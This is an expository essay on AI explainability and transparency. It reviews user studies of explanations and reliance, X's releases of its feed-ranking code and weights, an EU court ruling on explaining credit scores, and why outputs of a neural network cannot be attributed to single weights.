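In many other tasks, as with the flats, people with a model would have done better by copying its predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They compared each combination of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

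*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find new experiments and extract their results. The meta-analysis estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap widely, so the shortfall has not necessarily grown.

Both estimates use a demanding standard, because a person working with an AI can do far better than they would alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are better than the model can tell which advice to reject, while people who are worse reject good advice along with bad. If so, people will lose more by overruling models as the models improve.

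Neither of these averages measures what an explanation adds, because neither compares one display with another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) addresses the question more directly. It reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Explanations based on input features, explanations based on examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect on this ability. Techniques that push people to think before they accept advice did help, which is consistent with the third flat-price experiment, where people gave their own estimates first. Each of these conclusions rests on only one to three experiments.

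### Where explanations made people more accurate

Cohen and colleagues got their best results for explanations in their third study, which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, which require analysing a short argument. The researchers chose ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly, and divided 80 students into four groups. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also read its explanations got 72.5% right, better than the AI's own 60%. Students who read explanations written by human experts got 55.5% right, significantly less than those who read the AI's explanations.

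With explanations, students accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw the answers alone. The explanations also helped them correct more of its wrong answers (47.5%, compared with 27.5%), though they still failed to correct more than half. The AI gave six right answers and four wrong ones, so the students' overall accuracy with explanations was 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%.

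A written explanation may suit a written argument because the reader can compare the two step by step and see where a step fails. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues offer this as one possibility, but the AI models and the quality of their explanations also differed between the studies, so the type of task may not be the cause.

Evidence from people doing their own jobs is rarer. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments comparing help from a black-box AI with the same kind of help plus a heatmap. In the first, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Those with heatmaps had a median error rate about one-fifth that of workers with the black box. In the second, heatmaps also improved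 performance on a task using chest X-rays.

A heatmap on a circuit board shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can then recognise a defect or see that there is none. The heatmaps on Cohen and colleagues' puzzles also marked regions, but solving those puzzles requires finding a rule that connects several panels, and a marked region does not reveal the rule. Neither display contained any of the model's weights.

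Expertise does not guarantee a benefit. Across all of Chen, Li and colleagues' rounds, the trained tutors were less accurate than the people recruited online (71.2% versus 74.7%) because they more often overruled GPT-4 when it was right.

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, gave experts something much closer to the lender's coefficients. They worked with screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a linear model with 461 input features that gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20, and one team of screeners said they wished they knew how it reached the score. The researchers designed several displays, including a list of how much each feature had raised or lowered a child's score, and tested them on 13 screeners and 12 people from outside the field, using synthetic data and real case descriptions with the names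 changed.

The screeners called the list helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, and the outsiders in 90.7%. Neither group ever called a ranking of the features' general importance helpful. The outsiders said they had used the model a lot or a great deal in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One outsider deferred to it on a confusing case.

Participants also had a problem like the one with the flats' room coefficient. The model used a child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, so a band could contribute a great deal while the numeric age contributed nothing. The researchers merged such features and cut the default list to ten. They did not measure whether the list led to better decisions about children, so its high rating shows only that people liked having it.

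### A chatbot's guesses about its user

A chatbot has far too many weights to list on a screen. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, instead built a dashboard beside the chat window that showed users what the chatbot's activations suggested about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot was an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters.

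Each guess came from a probe, a small linear model that converted a weighted sum of 5,120 activations into a probability, such as the probability that the user was over 64. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations in which language models played users of known age, gender and so on. The weights in that sum belonged to the probe, not the chatbot, and dashboard users saw only the resulting percentages.

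The probes were right at least 94% of the time on artificial conversations kept out of training. But with the study's 19 human participants, they averaged 78% for age, gender and education after six turns. Over all turns, they were right about men 70.4% of the time and about women 58.6%.

Users could also change a guess. The software then shifted the chatbot's activations in the direction associated with the new value, and the chatbot answered again. One participant had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. Because users could change a guess and see the answer change, they had direct evidence that something inside the chatbot affected its answers.

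Even a wrong guess could be informative. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man who had not mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classed him as female. Like the people who used the mood program, he already knew the right answer, so he could spot the error and connect it with the bad advice.

Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its guesses about them were correct. Some trusted it less after finding stereotyped answers, including a woman who got better advice after she set her gender to male. Five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses at all, and seven worried about privacy, but on average participants rated their desire to see the guesses at 6.1 out of 7. Most participants were students or researchers, and nearly all had a background in science or technology. Chen, Wu and colleagues were exploring a design and did not test whether the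 dashboard helped people make better use of the chatbot's advice.

### Why the results conflict

The results conflict less when they are sorted by what the researchers measured.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | 103 students | Grading procedure, with or without the underlying numbers | Trust | Procedure restored disappointed students' trust, numbers undid this |
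| Springer and Whittaker | 41 online | Words coloured by weight | Perceived accuracy | Down 1.4 points when the rating matched the user's, up 1.8 when it was 3 points off |
| Zytek and colleagues | 13 screeners, 12 others | Contribution of each feature | Opinion | Helpful in about 91% of case reviews |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | 19, mostly students or researchers | Chatbot's guesses about the user | Opinion | Wish to see them: 6.1 out of 7 |
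| Cheng and colleagues | 199 online | Weighted attributes | Understanding and trust | 0.6 to 0.8 more correct answers out of 12, no change in trust |
| Xuan and colleagues | 200 lay people | Four kinds of explanation | Understanding | 50% to 85% grasped the content, 39% or fewer its limits |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | 47 tutors, 48 online | Written reasons | Decisions | No significant change in accuracy, more overreliance |
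| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 100 students | Written reasons or heatmaps | Decisions | No significant change in accuracy |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 80 students | Written reasons | Decisions | Accuracy up from 48.5% to 72.5% |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | Factory workers | Heatmaps | Decisions | Median error rate cut to about one-fifth |

Trust is the least informative of these measures. It can fall because a display exposes a real flaw, as it did for some users of the mood program and the chatbot, or rise because a display is reassuring. People also tend to trust a model that agrees with them. When Zytek and colleagues asked screeners what had made them trust the model more, the most common answer was that they agreed with its score. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly for this reason without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

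Understanding a model is a better guide, but it is not enough for a good decision. Someone who can predict that a model will price a flat at $1.5 million still needs knowledge from outside the model to judge whether the flat is worth that much. Factory inspectors have this knowledge from experience, and readers of an argument can work much of it out from the text. People pricing flats in an unfamiliar city mostly lack it, and they can't get it from a list of coefficients.

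Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About a third simulated the AI instead of building one. A loan officer who handles similar applications every day is more like the factory inspectors than like most of these participants. None of the studies in the table gave such a person a model's weights and then counted the mistakes.

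## What can the public learn from published code, formulas or weights?

Participants in these experiments had to interpret a display on their own, usually within minutes. When a company publishes its code or formulas, a few outsiders with time and skill can search them for faults and tell everyone else, much as the flat-price researchers found their model's weak spot by reading its coefficients. Their findings depend on what the company releases. The social network X has released parts of its ranking system in several steps since 2023. In 2025, the European Union's highest court ruled on what a credit-scoring company must tell the people it scores.

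### How X scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, shows its users a feed called "For You", which mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from strangers. A model predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. In the documentation of its code, X (2026) gives the formula that turns these predictions into a score:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

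A ranking weight is a number that people at X set by hand to determine how much a reaction counts. It is separate from the model's learned weights, which produce the probabilities.

The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the ranking weights that X published in August 2026. The example below uses four of them, with invented probabilities for one user and two posts. The real sum has about sixty terms, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code.

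| Reaction | Ranking weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Score | | | 0.108 | | 0.096 |

Post A ranks higher. But if the model had estimated the chance of a report on post B at 0.02% instead of 0.04%, post B would have scored 0.143 and ranked first with the same ranking weights. Someone who knows all the ranking weights still can't work out the order of the posts without the probabilities, which come from a neural network.

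### What each release revealed

| Release | What X published | What outsiders could find out | What they still could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the code, and the ranking weights | How much a reply counted compared with a like | What the trained model would predict |
| January 2026 | Code for a new system built around a neural network | Which reactions raise or lower a score | By how much |
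| May 2026 | More code, and a small trained model | Whether the ranking method runs as described | What the live model would predict |
| August 2026 | The new ranking weights, and rules that limit who sees a post | How much each reaction counts, and why a post may reach followers but not strangers | What the live model would predict |

The 2023 ranking weights showed that the company valued replies far more than likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with, so a reply was worth 27 likes. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) puts a reply at 27 retweets, which seems to be a slip, and a reply that drew a response from the author at 75. If the second figure is right, a retweet weighed 1 and an ordinary reply was worth 13.5 retweets.

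Readers made larger mistakes with the rest of the code. Many focused on labels such as "author_is_republican" and "author_is_elon". Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest'*, reported that the labels were only for collecting metrics, according to comments in the code, and that the release did not show how the company used them. Others announced that they had found ranking parameters, but CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* pointed out that these belonged to the step that fetches posts before ranking begins. An engineer who went through the code told Robison that it contained none of the trained model data and that the release lacked substance without it.

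The ranking weights also went out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says the company changed the file that held them soon after publishing it, and warns that platforms often adjust such numbers. Elon Musk, the owner, had promised regular updates, but Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) says they never came.

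### A new system without its numbers

According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements users see, and to repeat this every four weeks. The code, which appeared on 20 January, described a new ranking model, Phoenix, adapted from the language model Grok. In the older system, engineers defined hundreds of input features by hand, such as whether a post contained an image. Phoenix works from a user's past likes, replies and other reactions, and X says it has removed every hand-made feature.

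X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons". Outsiders could therefore see that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not how strongly, as heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted. The release also lacked Phoenix's learned weights and training data.

The researchers Engadget interviewed were unimpressed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave a false impression that someone could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking posts, could not reproduce X's system because he had the code but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever the surrounding code does. Users were posting advice on how to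 go viral, including one thread with more than 350,000 views, but Thickstun said nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argues that the feed's political slant no longer has to be written into the code. In his account, the model learns to show posts that draw many reactions, and because angry and insulting posts do, it favours them without anyone having written a rule. The mechanism is plausible, and a Stanford-led study of the feed, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Readers of the January code could neither confirm nor refute Wiedemann's account, because any such preference would be in the learned weights.

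Musk presented the release as a victory for transparency that no other social media company could match. heise points to pressure from the EU as another possible motive. The EU had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over shortcomings in transparency, and other proceedings were under way.

The next big release, on 15 May, included a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone could download and run, and more of the surrounding code, but not enough to run the whole system. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found that the part that assembles the feed does not compile because it refers 18 times to a module that X had not published. Reading the code still reveals some of what it does. For example, it contains a step that predicts a user's gender, though it does not show what X does with the prediction.

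### The ranking weights return

On 13 August 2026, X published the ranking weights it had withheld in January, along with the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. The company said it wanted people to be able to check for themselves whether a platform limits their reach and whether the system is fair. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said the aim was to let people audit and criticise the code. Coleman also suggested that users give the code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts.

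Misreadings of the ranking weights spread within a day. Because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, people wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 / 0.5 = 468). X added an explanation to the code on 14 August. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all. In the example above, the risk of a report lowers post A's score by 0.012 points, about a quarter of what the chance of a like adds.

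The August code did answer some questions that users had asked for years. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments X makes after the sum. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, so the version of post B that scored 0.143 would drop to 0.107, just behind post A, if the user followed only A's author. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Separate rules decide whether a user may see a post at all, and these are stricter for posts from authors the user doesn't follow. A post flagged by a spam filter can therefore be hidden from non-followers while followers still see it, which is much of what users mean by "shadowbanning". X also began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility.

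Releases have continued since. In early December, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the language model Claude, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the ranking weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Mick took this to mean that the reaction now counts more heavily against a post. But the ranking weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so one "not interested" offset 86.4 likes of equal probability in August and 78.7 in December. The penalty did grow relative to the weight of a copied link, which stayed at 20. As with the lender's −3, readers can learn little from the size of a ranking weight without comparing it with the others.

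Readers also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Mick found a new rule that gives posts no points for predicted replies if they fish for replies, but could not confirm that it was in force, because one switch was not in the public code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to publish all of X's code once a security review was complete, and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it. Some scientists saw the August code before its release, but reading code in advance does not verify that the live system matches it. An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing* (2026), lists Phoenix's live learned weights among the things X still withheld.

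### A refused phone contract

X chose what to publish, whereas a company that scores people's credit in the EU has legal duties to each of them. A case from Austria tested how far those duties go. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low. Langenbucher and Bauer write in *Explaining Credit Scores* that when she asked Dun & Bradstreet about her score, it gave her one that indicated excellent credit.

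An Austrian court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this decision then had to determine what the company should hand over. An expert it had appointed wanted, among other things, the personal data behind each input feature, the value of each feature for this customer, and exactly how the model turned those values into a score. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

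The customer is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard because, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it is not "sufficiently concise and intelligible". Langenbucher and Bauer add that a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not meet it either. The court therefore objects to a complex formula because a lay person cannot use it, whether or not the formula is secret.

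The court suggested that a company could instead tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Suppose the lender from earlier requires a score of 6 and refuses the applicant who earned $40,000, missed one payment and scored 5. It could tell her that with no missed payments she would have scored 8 and received the loan. She could then check whether she missed a payment, and dispute the refusal if she did not.

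The user studies give this suggestion mixed support. Changing an applicant's details helped people understand Cheng and colleagues' admissions model, but many of Xuan and colleagues' participants misread an explanation like the one the court suggests.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the information was a trade secret. The court held that trade secrecy can limit what the customer sees, but that national law may not automatically deny access because of it. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

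Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final decision. Most credit scoring systems count as high-risk. Whoever uses the system, such as the phone operator, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, which could delay this right in practice too.

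### What auditors could do with the model itself

Langenbucher and Bauer, professors at Goethe University in Frankfurt, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. A customer may not understand a formula, but an expert acting for her might, and could explain it simply. Nobody outside the company can do this without access to the model. The company also chooses which "what if" examples to present, and it has an interest in choosing flattering ones.

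The lender could do this without saying anything false. Suppose it also takes 2 points from applicants in certain postcodes and requires a score of 5. An applicant in one of these areas, with an income of $40,000 and one missed payment, scores 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. She would have got the loan with a score of 6 if she hadn't missed the payment, or with a score of 5 if she had lived in a different postcode. If the lender mentions only the missed payment, she won't learn that her postcode also kept her from getting the loan. An auditor with a copy of the model could find this out by changing only the postcode and seeing that the loan is then approved.

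The auditor could run the same test without the weights if the lender agreed to score any application the auditor sent. But the lender could then limit the number of tests, see what the auditor was looking for, or change the model halfway through. An auditor with the weights and the code to run them can test thousands of cases in private, and others can repeat the work on exactly the same model.

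Some tests require a model's weights, no matter how many outputs the company provides. Chen, Wu and colleagues could build their chatbot dashboard because Meta had published the chatbot's weights, which let them read and alter its activations. With only the chatbot's answers, they could not have directly changed one of its guesses about a user and tested whether its advice changed too.

X's small model is a more recent and more modest example. According to Machine Learning At Scale, outsiders can run it from start to finish on a sample of sports content and verify that it scores each post independently of the others in its batch, as X's documentation describes. This matters for fairness between authors, since a post's score should not depend on which other posts are scored with it. But the small model has only two layers, and the live one is almost certainly far larger. Outsiders can test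 the method by running the small model, but they cannot find out this way what the live model has learned about angry posts or political parties.

Researchers can study a feed's effects without published code, formulas or weights. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which they switched X's feed algorithm on for some users and off for others, and they submitted their paper more than a year before X released the code for its present system. Such experiments can measure how the feed affects people, which code cannot show, but they are less suited to finding the cause of those effects. With the live model, a researcher could enter two posts that differ only in tone or in the party they praise, and compare the predicted probabilities.

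Phoenix contains learned numbers for individual users, so publishing the full live model could expose something about their behaviour. It could also make the feed easier to game, but the Knight First Amendment Institute does not consider this an argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. Langenbucher and Bauer propose narrower access for credit scores, in which a neutral body, probably a public one, would examine the model directly and produce standard explanations for anyone who asks. If the model were a large network, that body would have to learn about it mostly by testing it, because the network's individual weights have no plain meaning, unlike the lender's 2 and −3.

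## Why can an output not be split among single weights?

The lender's score can be divided exactly among its weights because each weight appears in only one term of the sum. In a neural network, later weights multiply results that earlier weights helped to produce, so the output can't be divided this way, even in a network with only three weights.

### A network with three weights

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, a single hidden unit h, and an output y:

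h = max(0, 2a − b)

y = 3h

Its weights are 2, −1 and 3, and max(0, …) is the nonlinear step that turns a negative sum into zero. For the input a = 2, b = 1, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, so h is 3 and y is 9.

A natural way to measure what a weight contributes is to set it to zero and see how the output changes, which researchers call ablation. The table gives the results for two inputs.

| Weight set to zero | Output for (2, 1) | Change | Output for (1, 3) | Change |
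|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 12 | +3 | 6 | +6 |
| 3 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each weight is credited with the amount the output falls when that weight is removed. For the input (2, 1), the three weights get credits of 9, −3 and 9. These sum to 15, but the output is only 9.

The excess arises because the weights 2 and 3 both get credit for the same part of the output. Input a adds 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to the output and input b adds 3 × (−1) × 1 = −3, which makes 9. That divides the output between the two inputs, but not between the weights, because the weights 2 and 3 are both factors of the 12, and removing either one removes all of it. The 12 can't be split between the two weights, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its width and its height.

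The credits also change with the input. For (1, 3), the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the unit produces 0. Without the weight 2, the sum is −3, and the unit still produces 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in larger networks, where a unit that stays at zero has no influence on anything after it, so a network appears not to use all its weights on every input. Unlike the lender's −3, which counts the same for every applicant, the weight 2 in this network greatly affects the output for one input and has no effect for another.

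The effect of removing the 2 also depends on the other weights. If the −1 were already zero, removing the 2 would lower the output for (2, 1) by 12 instead of 9. If the 3 were already zero, removing the 2 would change nothing.

### Ablation and gradients

Researchers ablate weights in real models in much the same way. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people can describe what single weights do. They ran small language models on a body of text twice, once intact and once with a single weight set to zero, and compared the predictions at every position. In all four models, the effect of one weight on the average prediction error ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001. The smallest effects could not be distinguished from noise.

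When researchers ablate a whole unit, they often set it to its average activation instead of zero, because a unit that is usually active may never be at zero in normal use. If h in the small network averages 2, replacing its activation of 3 with the average lowers the output from 9 to 6, while replacing it with zero lowers the output to 0. The unit's measured importance is therefore 3 or 9, depending on which replacement the researcher chooses.

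Ablation is also slow, because each weight needs its own run. Testing every weight of Kimi K3 on a single input would take trillions of runs. Computing gradients takes much less computation. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the output changes in response to a slight change in that weight. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the weights, and training uses the same procedure to determine how to adjust them.

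Raising the weight of 2 to 2.01 raises the output for (2, 1) from 9 to 9.06, so its gradient is 0.06 / 0.01 = 6. Multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were zero.

| Weight | Gradient for (2, 1) | Weight × gradient | Actual fall when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The estimate for the weight 2 is too high because it is calculated as if the output kept falling at the same rate until the weight reached zero. In fact, the output reaches zero when the weight is still 0.5, and then stops falling. The estimates add up to 18, twice the output, because every route from an input to the output passes through two weights, and the route's contribution is counted in full for both.

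Gradients are more misleading for (1, 3). The unit is off and a small change to any weight leaves it off, so all three gradients are zero. Removing the −1 turns the unit on and raises the output from 0 to 6, but someone relying on gradients would conclude that no weight mattered.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a weight, and an ablation measures the effect of removing it completely, so the two can give different results without either being wrong. Both are useful to an engineer who plans to change the weight, but neither measures the weight's share of the current output.

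### Different weights, same outputs

Changing the weights from 2, −1 and 3 to 4, −2 and 1.5 doubles the hidden unit's activation, which becomes max(0, 4a − 2b), and halves the output weight. These changes cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input. For (2, 1), the activation is now 6 and the output is 1.5 × 6 = 9, as before.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
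| Weight on a | 2 | 4 |
| Its gradient for (2, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Output weight | 3 | 1.5 |
| Its gradient for (2, 1) | 3 | 6 |

In the original network, the output weight is larger than the weight on a and has the smaller gradient. In the rescaled network, the output weight is smaller and has the larger gradient. So neither a weight's size nor its gradient reliably measures its importance. The ablation results are the same in both networks, as is the product of each weight and its gradient.

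The size of the lender's weights also depended on a unit of measurement, which a reader could look up, but a hidden unit has no label that gives its scale.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey changes like this one, which alter a network's weights but not its outputs. Rescaling by any positive number works for units that use max(0, …). It fails for some other common nonlinear steps, such as the S-shaped sigmoid function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Reordering works for any nonlinear step, provided all units in the layer use the same one. An engineer can swap two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and each unit in the next layer will receive the same total as before.

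*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the number of possible orders of the units at no less than the product of the factorials of the layers' widths, which is about 10^158 for one layer of 100 units. If two engineers train the same design from different random starting weights, they have no reason to expect the weight in row 5, column 3 to do the same job in both networks.

After rescaling or reordering, an engineer can still follow a particular weight to its new value or position. Some changes to a language model make this impossible. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each piece of text draws on the others. In its original design, attention multiplies two tables of weights together, and only their product affects the result. Just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, endless pairs of tables have the same product. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible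 matrix can be used to remix the two tables without changing their product. Each new weight is then a blend of many old ones. Although the two models give identical answers, setting a new weight to zero has a different effect from setting any of the old ones to zero.

Where weights can be remixed, the result of an ablation depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach, as well as on how the model turns inputs into outputs. The other sets are therefore relevant even though a lender or a chatbot company runs one particular set, and an ablation on that set has a definite result.

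### When one part can stand in for another

In the small network, two weights each got credit for the same product. The opposite happens when two parts can do the same job. Suppose that a network's output is

y = min(1, h1 + h2)

and that both hidden units have an activation of 1. Their sum is 2, and the cap reduces the output to 1. If an engineer removes h1, the output is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. If the engineer removes h2 instead, it is again 1. Only removing both brings it down to 0.

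Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither affects the output. The gradients are also zero, because the sum of 2 is well above the cap and a small change to either unit leaves the output the same. The credits in this network sum to 0 instead of 1, whereas in the three-weight network they summed to 15 instead of 9.

Similarly, when researchers disable one component of a language model, others may partly make up for the loss. They call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Barez and colleagues list it among the reasons why finding the component behind a behaviour does not guarantee that changing that component will control the behaviour.

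Testing combinations of weights would expose the backup, but there are too many to test. Three weights can be present or absent in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and 30 weights in more than a billion. Some methods, such as Shapley values, average over combinations to get shares that do add up, but the averaging rule is a convention.

### Several concepts in one unit

So far each unit has had one role. Real networks are harder to interpret because a concept may be spread over many units, and each unit may take part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of spreading a concept over many units, called distributed representation, to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on those concepts.

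One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more internal features than it has units. An internal feature is a pattern of activations that stands for some concept. The smallest interesting case has three internal features, A, B and C, and two units. The units here just add up their inputs, without the nonlinear step, so their activations can be negative. Each internal feature is an arrow whose coordinates are the activations of unit 1 and unit 2:

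```
   B (−0.5, 0.87)
        \
         \
          o--------- A (1, 0)
         /
        /
   C (−0.5, −0.87)
```

Three arrows on a flat page cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the best arrangement spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart. The next layer recovers an internal feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

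- If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, which become 0. The reading is perfect.
- If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). A and B each read 0.5 and C reads 0. The network detects both, but at half strength.
- If all three are present, the arrows cancel, the activations are (0, 0), and the network detects nothing.

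Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together, as is the case for most pairs of concepts in ordinary text. The drawback is that no unit represents only one concept. Setting unit 1 to zero erases A, but also reduces the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75.

Turning all three arrows by 90 degrees changes every weight but leaves every reading the same, because the readings depend only on the angles between the arrows. A then lies along unit 2, so setting unit 1 to zero now leaves A untouched and reduces B and C to 0.25. Barez and colleagues explain that the same freedom exists in the main channel that carries information between a language model's layers. Its units apply no nonlinear step, so nothing there ties a concept to a particular unit. Inside some blocks, each unit does apply its own nonlinear step, so turning the arrows would change the result and single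 units are more likely to mean something.

If each internal feature is only meant to be copied, the ideal connection from A to B is 0. In the picture, it is −0.5 because the two arrows share a page. Olah, Turner and Conerly call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). These weights affect the calculation but do not reflect anything the network learned about A and B. In one of their experiments, 100 internal features shared 20 dimensions. In a more realistic version, the interference weights were often as large as the useful ones, so ignoring small weights would not have removed them. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary.

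Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic later found the same thing in a small language model trained on real text (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They calculated the model's virtual weights. A virtual weight is the combined effect of all the raw weights along a path between two things that people can name, such as a piece of text and a possible next piece. The −0.5 between A and B is a virtual weight. The model had one layer, with 2.9 million raw weights and about 331 million virtual weights.

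For the text piece "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output made "utions" more likely as the next piece. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight could only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually outweighed it. When the model completed the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, every path gave moderate support to the correct final "E", although none ranked it first. Across the model, helpful and harmful virtual weights came in all sizes. Each one typically helped in some places and hurt in others, so Turner and colleagues needed a lot of text to tell whether it helped on average.

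It is less certain whether superposition explains why units in large language models respond to several concepts, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Methods based on superposition have extracted millions of internal features. Many of these features are easier to interpret than single units, and changing some of them changes what the model does. But these methods can find interpretable patterns even where there is no superposition, and units can come to respond to several concepts even in networks with enough units for each concept to have its own.

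### How many weights can a model lose?

Engineers can delete many of a model's weights, as we would expect if most weights do little on their own. This is called pruning, and it makes models smaller and cheaper to run. According to Turner and colleagues, engineers can delete roughly 90% of an image model's weights without losing accuracy if they retrain the rest. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that pretrained language models and similar networks can lose 30% to 50% of their weights without any retraining, but that performance collapses sharply if pruning continues. Engineers can also remove whole layers. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), models that had lost 30% to 50% of their weights this way did almost as well after further training, though they only had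 to represent texts as numbers, not write.

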